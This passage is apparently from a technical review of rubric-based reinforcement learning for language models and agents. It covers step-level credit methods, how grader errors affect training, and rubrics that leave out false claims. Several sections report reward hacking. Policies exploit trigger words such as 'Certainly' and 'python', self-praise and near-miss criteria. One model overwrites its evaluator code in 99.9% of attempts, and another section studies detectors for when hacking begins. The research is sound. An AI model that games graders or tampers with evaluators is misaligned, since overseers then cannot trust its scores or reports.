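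The importance categories seem to have contributed little, since the model scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model finds it hard to anticipate the mistakes that matter. The wording of the pitfalls may also have played a part. They say that pitfalls are phrased so that avoiding the mistake earns credit, but the one in their bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", so an answer that leaves out the warning would meet the criterion if it were read literally.

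### From answers to tool use

Another team at Scale AI applied the method to agents. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that require tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each criterion from the tool calls and their outputs, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that passed.

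After training, the model's average coverage of the rubric items on MCP Atlas, Scale AI's benchmark for this kind of work, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks scoring at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The trained agent also repeated fewer calls and more often reported that it was finished instead of reaching the step limit.

These results show that a rubric reward can improve a tool-using agent, but the experiment had no comparison run, so they don't show that it works better than another reward. Scale AI supplied both the training data and the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on tasks of a different style.

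Dumitru and colleagues write that partial credit teaches the model which tool calls were relevant, but their own sample rollout suggests otherwise. The agent has to review billing complaints and customer feedback, and it makes 14 tool calls. It picks the wrong support ticket, but from that ticket it correctly looks up the author of the first comment and that person's last login. Then it looks for the customer feedback in a stock-market tool and downloads a company's share prices. Plain GRPO gives the lookup of the comment's author and the download of share prices the same advantage. Useful calls appear more often in good attempts, so the model may still learn the difference over many rollouts, but slowly.

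### Credit for stages and steps

Credit assignment means dividing a final score among the decisions that led to it. One option is to grade the work in smaller pieces. In *RubricEM* (2026), a research agent first writes a plan that includes its own grading criteria, meant to govern the substance of its answer. Training then scores each stage of the research separately, and all the tokens in a stage share one advantage. A poor search stage no longer reduces the credit for a good writing stage, but useful and useless searches within one stage still get equal credit. In *DRACO* (2026), Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues object that scoring every stage takes many grader calls and ties the method to one kind of task.

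TRCA, the method by Zhang and colleagues, grades every single step but does so with fixed rules, so training needs no calls to a language model for grading. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 rules for each environment, five of each kind:

- Evidence rules give credit when a step reveals something relevant to the task.
- Execution rules give credit when a step completes a required operation.
- Invalidity rules subtract credit for malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated actions.

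The software fills in the details of the rules for each task. If an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat an apple and put it on the table, the rules cover the apple, the heating and the table. Finding the apple earns evidence credit, and picking it up earns execution credit. 80% of the step reward's weight goes to conditions that no earlier step has met, to stop the agent from collecting the same credit repeatedly.

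TRCA adds these step rewards to the environment's success signal and compares each step with others taken in similar situations. The agent still learns when every rollout in a group fails, because a failed attempt that found the apple scores higher than one that didn't. The rules depend on structured feedback from the environment, such as a rejected command or a product's listed colour, so they couldn't be used to judge whether a paragraph in a bank memo makes a sound argument.

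### Tracing verdicts back to steps

DRACO, developed at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University, grades each finished rollout once and has the grader identify the steps responsible for each verdict. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria based on the task, then adds more based on each rollout, including criteria that cover the agent's mistakes. The software merges these into one rubric for the group of rollouts and drops any criterion that no rollout failed. The reward is the number of criteria passed minus the number failed, divided by the total of the two, ignoring criteria that don't apply to the rollout.

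Each step then gets a quality score $Q_j$, which is the share of passed criteria among those that cite it. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if the whole rollout has a positive advantage and $1-Q_j$ if it has a negative one. If the step contains $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together contain $N$, each token in it receives the advantage

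$$
a_j=A\,\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k},
$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the rollout.

Suppose a rollout has three steps of equal length and an advantage of −1. Only passed criteria cite the first step, one passed and one failed criterion cite the second, and only failed criteria cite the third. Plain GRPO would give each step −1, but DRACO gives them 0, −1 and −2. If the rollout's advantage were +1, DRACO would give them 2, 1 and 0. In both cases the total is the same as under plain GRPO, and a step's share of it doesn't grow with the step's length.

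This rule limits the damage from a wrong citation, which can move credit between steps but can't turn a penalty into a reward. A wrong verdict is more serious. If the grader accepts a false claim and the rollout's score rises above the group's average, the step that misled the grader counts as high quality and receives more than an equal share of the reinforcement. Step-level credit helps a policy learn faster from an accurate grader, but it could also speed up learning from a grader's mistakes.

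### Credit for new evidence

A research agent's searches are hard to judge from the final report alone, because the agent may find a good source and not use it. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than DeepRubric, grades what each tool call brings back. For every criterion, the software keeps a list of the supporting points found so far. When the agent opens a page, the grader compares the page with that list and awards 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The credits add up across criteria, to a maximum of 1.

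In the desalination example, the first page that gives the energy use of reverse osmosis might earn 0.5 for that criterion, while a later page with the same figure would earn nothing. A search earns credit if the agent later opens one of its results and finds something useful. It earns less if the short extracts of unopened results support a criterion.

The software standardises these credits over all the research steps in the group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Report writing gets only the ordinary advantage. The step credit raised the average on three benchmarks by 3.5 points with the lists of earlier evidence but by only about half a point without them, probably because the agent could then earn credit by retrieving the same facts again.

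This grading gave the grader about 29 more tasks per rollout. Training was still faster than with plain GRPO, taking 64 hours instead of 75 for 200 training steps, because the agent learned to finish its research in fewer steps. These times don't reflect the cost of the separate machines and services that ran the grader.

### What step-level credit added

The table compares each method with the closest version that lacks its step credit. For TRCA, that version is GiGPO, which also compares steps taken in similar situations but has no rubric. The TRCA figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

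| Method and benchmark | Without | With | Who or what scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRCA, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 86.7 | 92.0 | The environment |
| TRCA, shopping (WebShop) | 65.0 | 78.4 | The environment |
| DRACO, everyday apps (AppWorld), standard tasks | 82.1 | 85.3 | Unit tests |
| DRACO, AppWorld, harder tasks | 59.3 | 61.5 | Unit tests |
| Dr.Credit, ResearchQA | 75.4 | 79.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
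| Dr.Credit, DeepResearchBench | 43.2 | 46.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Dr.Credit, ResearchRubrics | 46.8 | 50.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The TRCA and DRACO results are more convincing because programs measured success, so a policy can't raise its scores by producing output that a language model grader favors. Some of the gains are less impressive because earlier methods already scored high. Plain GRPO reached 71.4 on WebShop, and GraphGPO reached 91.7 on ALFWorld, so TRCA's lead on ALFWorld is within the noise.

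DRACO's gain also depended on the rubric. Adding step credit raised the average across benchmarks from 53.3 to 55.7 when the criteria were written for the group's own rollouts, but lowered it from 52.7 to 52.0 when all tasks shared a fixed rubric. General criteria may be too vague for the grader to identify which step met or failed them.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded Dr.Credit's reports during training, but Dr.Credit also improved under three graders that were not used in training. The policy therefore probably did not just learn to produce what one model scores highly. But all three graders are language models, and they could all give higher scores to reports that cover more ground. The ResearchRubrics benchmark is at least independent of generated rubrics, because experts wrote its criteria.

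Similar methods can assign credit to specific parts of one long output. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write interactive web applications. Its grader traces each failed criterion to the code that probably caused it. In a below-average attempt, that code receives three times the usual penalty. In an above-average attempt, the faulty code gets the normal update and the remaining code is reinforced slightly more. The pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications, rose from 33% to 41%. Penalising faulty code in above-average attempts as well gave only 37%.

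### Rubrics against program checks

AppWorld has unit tests for every task, so Gandhi and colleagues could compare rubric rewards with rewards from those tests. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks, once with the tests as the reward and several times with rubrics and no access to the tests. The untrained model completed 69.4% of the standard test tasks. Training on unit tests raised this to 80.0%, the simplest rubric version to 81.1% and the full DRACO method to 85.3%. It is surprising that training on the unit tests produced the smallest gain, since the same tests were used to score every model.

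The likely reason is that the test reward was all-or-nothing, whereas a rubric gives partial credit. Jin and colleagues found that partial credit helped even when both kinds of reward came from a rubric. Their model started at 26.9% on MiniAppBench. Rewarding only applications that met every criterion left it at 27.0%, but a graded reward raised it to 33.0%. The graded reward was 0 for code with basic errors, 0.1 for an application that failed when run, and between 0.2 and 1 for a working one, depending on how well it met the rubric. A fairer test for AppWorld would reward the share of unit tests passed.

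Training with rubrics did not always give the best results. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model, completed 62.9% of the standard AppWorld tasks when trained with DRACO and 66.2% when trained with SALT, a method that divides credit for a known outcome among steps. Results also depended on the quality of the grader. DRACO's average across benchmarks was 55.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge but 52.1 when Qwen3.6-27B judged its own work, only about a point above the run trained on unit tests.

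## How training exploits the grader's mistakes

DRACO's results were worse with a weaker grader, but the harm a grader's mistakes do in training depends less on their number than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. If a mistake depends on something in the output, such as a certain phrase, the policy may learn to produce that phrase.

### Random errors

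Suppose a grader credits a share $f$ of unmet criteria and refuses a share $n$ of met ones, purely by chance. An output that truly meets a share $p$ of its criteria earns $p(1-n)$ for those it meets and $(1-p)f$ for those it doesn't, so its expected score is

$$
p(1-n)+(1-p)f = f+p(1-f-n).
$$

With $f=n=0.1$, an output that meets 40% of its criteria scores 0.42 on average, and one that meets 60% scores 0.58. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but the better output still scores higher. The order reverses only if $f$ and $n$ add up to more than 1.

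Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled how such errors affect GRPO when every output is either right or wrong. The model predicts that wrong answers die out if $1-f-n$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the policy drifts. While the sign stays the same, the amount of error affects only the speed of training. When they added random errors to the test results while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted.

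GRPO divides by the spread of scores in a group, so shrinking all score differences by the same factor would change nothing. Random grading errors slow learning because they also add spread. If the policy gets a task right 10% of the time, a right answer's advantage is on average about 3.3 higher than a wrong answer's with a perfect grader, but only about 2.1 higher with $f=n=0.1$.

Slower learning still lowers final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares final scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments. The model scored 20.8 when the grader made no errors. At $1-f-n=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when the grader mostly erred by rejecting correct work and 14.6 when it mostly erred by crediting incorrect work. In another study the survey cites, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped 30% of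 the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

The pattern of random errors matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, each with three unit tests that work like a three-criterion rubric. When they inverted every test result in 20% of the groups, scores late in training stayed within a point of clean training, though the confidence interval includes a loss of about three points. When they instead inverted 10% of individual test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.854, an average over only two runs. Inverting a whole group reverses its update, but the intact groups outweigh it. Scattered errors disturb the ranking inside most groups, and a rubric grader's random errors are more likely to be scattered.

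### Errors the policy can learn to cause

The formula treats $f$ as a constant, but training can change it. In the laptop battery example, the grader at first credited 5 of the 60 replies that had no test figures. With $f$ at about 8% and $n$ at zero, the formula predicts almost no harm. After training, $f$ was 100%, and the criterion no longer gave a useful signal.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this under controlled conditions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the right answer, they could add one kind of error at a time to the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy.

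| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Rose more slowly, mostly to a similar level |
| Refused right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepted answers close to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

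Wrongly rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. This works only if the checker accepts some correct answers, because the policy gets no signal on a topic where the checker rejects everything.

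Wrong credits were more dangerous, but their effect depended on what else the model learned with them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Since every such answer earned the full reward, training no longer improved its arithmetic. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of doing sums.

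Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a feature $t$,

$$
C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),
$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the feature and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect grader. A positive value means that outputs with the feature tend to be better than the others in their group. In tests with many three-token triggers, common features with a negative value led to collapse, while features with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Even a rare feature could spread if its value was positive, because learning the task made it more common. Rare features with a negative value mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

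Reducing a checker's errors can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, whether too high or too low. When they made it accept wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models' true accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

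Language-model graders can produce similar failures without planted errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score on the real tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's reward kept rising. They trained once with each grader and did not identify what the policy exploited.

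Gupta and Joshi collected some cases in which the exploit is easier to see. One grader tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another grader, training on math problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to return an empty answer.

### A weak and a strong rubric grader

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same process in ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, sampling 16 answers per question. In each field, they trained once with the weak grader GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions.

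Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%, according to the panel's majority. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These are shares of all verdicts, since they and the agreement figure add up to 100%, so they can't serve as $f$ and $n$, although the paper calls them error rates. Converting them requires knowing what share of criteria were unmet. If it was 70%, for example, the medical figures would become $f=0.15$ and $n=0.23$. For any share between 30% and 90%, $1-f-n$ is positive in both fields, so the formula for random errors predicts only slower learning.

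To find out what training did instead, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy in the training grader's view. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$
\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}
$$

$w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint. $U_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion at $t$. If the grader newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

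| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credits went to criteria that the panel unanimously considered unmet. This share would be well above the grader's overall error rate even if the policy exploited nothing, because new credits often go to borderline criteria, where graders make more mistakes. But that would not explain why the share kept growing during training, so the growth is better evidence of exploitation than the final share.

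HealthBench scores show the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. GPT-4.1 graded the responses on HealthBench using criteria written by physicians, so the decline doesn't depend on the panel or the training rubrics. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini still ended above its starting score, so by this measure training against a poor grader was wasteful but did some good.

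The reference panel's verdicts are also uncertain. On human-labelled medical answers, its three members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, so it matched the human experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–21% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits that the panel judged incorrect may therefore be the panel's mistakes, or cases where experts would disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, only about four points lower, but training with it went very differently.

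Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so another random seed could give somewhat different figures. But when they repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, even though these larger policies gave better answers by the panel's standards.

### Mostly near misses

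None of this required the policy to discover a magic word. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader went wrong in each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, a criterion might require the answer to name a drug and its dose, and the answer names only the drug.
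- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer never stated. For example, the answer recommends a scan without giving the reason that the criterion requires, and the grader fills in the reason itself.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something too general or merely related, such as a remark about side effects where the criterion asks for kidney damage.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more text of the kind that graders already misjudged, rather than moving on to stranger tricks. Exploitation is therefore hard to spot by reading a few answers, because each looks like a reasonable attempt that falls slightly short.

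Mahmoud and colleagues take the similar proportions as a sign that the failures come from rubric grading itself rather than from one model's weaknesses. OpenAI made the two training graders and the model that described the errors, so a similar result with graders from other developers would make this interpretation more convincing.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The self-internalization gap, a second measure from Mahmoud and colleagues, uses only the policy and the rubric:

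1. The policy answers each test question ten times with the rubric in its instructions.
2. The software calculates how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view.
3. It calculates how probable the same policy finds the same answer when given only the question.
4. It subtracts the step 2 result from the step 3 result and averages over all answers.

With logarithms of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of each answer $o$ to question $x$ with rubric $C$, the gap is

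$$
\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\log P(o\mid x)-\log P(o\mid x,C)\bigr].
$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when the rubric is in its prompt. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without the rubric in its prompt, the gap moves towards zero.

This works because the policy can already follow a rubric it can see. Even before training, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when it was shown the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without the rubric. Answers written with the rubric therefore give the comparison a good target without using a grader.

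In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that rise during training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the panel's score both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward was still rising at or near the end.

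Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, though the benefit on the panel's score was small. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the highest training reward gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below. Developers also can't use the gap to detect anything the rubric leaves out, because its target answers come from following that rubric.

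### Planting biases in the grader

With natural graders, it is hard to tell which weakness the policy exploits or when it begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One grader scores an answer against the rubric, and another adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature:

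$$
R_{\text{training}}=R_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b,
$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The planted biases favoured certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed structure. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct. Qwen3.5-27B served as both graders.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not exploit blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench, possibly because these features were too rare there for it to find. Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

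| Dataset and bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with high-scoring answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Wang and colleagues divided the odds of finding the feature in answers that scored above 0.5 on the rubric by the odds of finding it in the rest. On VerInstruct, for example, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in high-scoring answers as in the others. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios.

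When good answers already contain a feature, ordinary training probably reinforces it along with the good work, so the policy soon produces it often enough to receive the bonus regularly. This fits the results on conditional advantage, which also measures whether a feature goes with good work. But six runs are too few to distinguish this explanation from others. For instance, both late onsets involve self-praise, which might be slow to appear for another reason.

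Once hacking began, the exploited feature usually became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The fixed structure spread more slowly, probably because the model had trouble producing it reliably. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to use each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. A larger model might not have this trouble.

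Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies without the bonus. They used IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for those trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed structure | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | 43.2 |
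| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The policy took longest to exploit the grader's bias toward self-praise, but that bias did the most damage in both cases and left the policy well below its starting point. A trial run of 300 steps would have shown no sign of it, and a general benchmark might also have missed it. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of chat answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The model comparing the answers may also have favored self-praise.

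The planted bonus was large, worth half of a full rubric score. Varying it between 0.3 and 1.0 did not change the order of the onsets, but natural biases may be much weaker, and several may act at once. The rubric grader is also a language model with its own biases, so the "clean" score is free only of the planted bias.

### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL provides cases where the start of hacking is known, so Wang and colleagues could test whether an agent can identify when it began from the logs developers normally have. The agent receives the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and writes code to count that feature over time. It then narrows down the step at which the feature began to rise sharply.

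The detector, running on Qwen3.5-plus, was off by 20 steps on average over the six hacked runs. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the fixed structure, which emerged so gradually that different threshold pairs gave dates ranging from step 301 to step 443. A general coding agent using the same model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor read a few outputs at each of 16 fixed points and judged each point separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, probably because a polite closing phrase looks harmless unless one sees that almost every answer now ends with it.

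All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it tests how well the detectors identify when hacking occurred, but not how often they raise false alarms. The planted features were also easy to count once someone had guessed what they were. Near misses like those Mahmoud and colleagues found can't be counted this way, because an agent would have to check the answers against the criteria to find them.

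### Agents that study the scorer

The policies in these experiments found the grader's weaknesses by trial and error. A capable agent can also work out deliberately what a grader rewards. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with poetry. An agent writes instructions that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the poems against a rubric that the agent never sees. The agent can revise its instructions until it has used up a fixed number of scores.

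Girit and colleagues scaled the scores so that poems written without guidance get 0 and poems written with the rubric in view get 1. In one run, the agent, Claude Fable 5, was graded with a hidden rubric that rewarded features of Milton's style. It first tried several styles, then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them one at a time, and removed some to check that they mattered. It reached 0.91 on new topics after 36 batches, which used 480 of the 1,000 scores available.

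That result comes from a single run on the hardest of five rubrics. The rubrics also gave partial credit for each feature, which made them easier to infer than all-or-nothing ones. The result isn't an example of reward hacking, since the agent's task was to satisfy the rubric, and the agent changed a prompt rather than a model's parameters. But it suggests that hiding a rubric from a capable agent gives little protection if the agent can see many scores. The same method would work on a grader's errors, because the scores don't separate credit the rubric calls for from credit the grader gives by mistake.

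Unlike a model that only writes an answer, an agent may also be able to change the grader or its evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the code that evaluated its programs. Its first tries at this failed and it stopped for a while, but later ones succeeded. In the end, it tampered with the evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Grading a copy of the work under a separate account, as the banking grader Gandalf does, would prevent this kind of tampering.

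Little is known about how much agents would exploit a rubric grader during long tasks. Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write single answers, without tools or files. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They found no study of how grader errors affect the training of agents, only audits of finished models. In one audit, 13 leading models exploited script-based graders for tool use in 0% to 22.3% of cases, without any training against those graders.

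## When the rubric leaves out what matters

A policy can also raise its score without any grading errors, by meeting every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a mild sunburn. The rubric gives one point for each of five pieces of advice: get out of the sun, cool the skin with water, apply a moisturizer, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor about severe blistering or fever. A short answer gives three of these and nothing else, so it scores 3/5. A long answer gives all five, but it also claims that putting ice directly on the skin speeds healing and that bursting blisters prevents infection. Both claims are false, and acting on them could damage the user's skin. The rubric doesn't mention ice or bursting blisters, so the long answer scores 5/5.

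The grader graded both answers correctly, yet training would reinforce the long one over the short one. Even adding a sixth criterion, that all the advice is correct, would not reverse the order. The long answer would score 5/6 and the short one 4/6, because two false claims together would lose one point, the same as a single missing fact.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric asks only for the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The paper distinguishes omissions like this from criteria that are too vague, such as one that lets a wrong definition of convergence pass.

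### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in their medical run with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, where the training score and the reference panel's score had stayed close together. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. They picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it.

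The judges also rated each answer without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. They saw each pair in both orders, and the table gives their average ratings.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
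| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better training grader reduced the drop in overall rating but did not prevent it. The rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and by about one point in medicine and 0.31 in science with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

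### Facts are easier to list than mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because a rubric writer can name the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be false, misleading, irrelevant or bloated. Most criteria are therefore presence-based, meaning that an output meets them by containing something. Absence-based criteria require an output to avoid something, such as an invented fact.

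A language model classified the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Presence-based criteria can still require true statements. Almost half of the total weight went to specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. If the rubric is right, the policy has to produce a true statement to earn that credit, but the criterion doesn't cover the rest of the answer.

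The largest rise was in criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The policy met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards. Yet the judges' safety rating fell slightly, so the added disclaimers apparently did not make the answers safer overall.

The answers also nearly tripled in average length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to have contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall.

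This evidence is only correlational, since length, false claims and rubric scores all rose during training. The training grader might also have credited longer answers too readily, which would encourage length whatever the mix of criteria. Training the same model on rubrics with different mixes of criteria, for example by adding negative ones, would test the effect of the mix directly. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed such experiments but did not run them.

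They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which they consider consistent with the better balance. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them, so the balance can't explain the smaller fall. It more likely comes from the different questions.

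On HealthBench, the policy's official score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly worse. A higher HealthBench score is therefore good evidence that answers cover more, but weaker evidence that they are better.

### How far to trust judges without a rubric

Removing the rubric does not remove the judges' biases. Language models often favor long answers, which would have helped the trained model, so in this respect the result is more convincing. But the instructions put the trained model at a disadvantage. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one, which is close to a description of the two sets of answers.

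The scale for factual correctness also penalizes length. An answer with no detectable errors gets 7, one with one or two minor errors gets 5, and one with five or more false claims gets 1. An answer three times as long as another, with the same error rate, will usually get a lower mark. This may be the right standard for medical advice, since a patient can act on any false claim, but it means that part of the fall in factual correctness comes from the number of claims.

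Judges without a rubric can also miss damage. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training with a planted bias toward certain words or blessing phrases lowered policies' HealthBench scores by three to four points. But on Arena-Hard, which compares whole answers, these policies scored 10.5 and 10.7, close to the 10.6 of the policy trained without a planted bias.

Human ratings of whole answers would help settle which judgment to trust. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, but only on single criteria. Physicians could compare the trained and untrained models' answers blind, without instructions about lists and errors. They could also distinguish harmless errors from dangerous advice and decide whether the extra coverage was worth the extra reading. If they preferred the trained model, the instructions to the judges would be the more likely problem,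 while a preference for the untrained model would be much stronger evidence against the rubrics.

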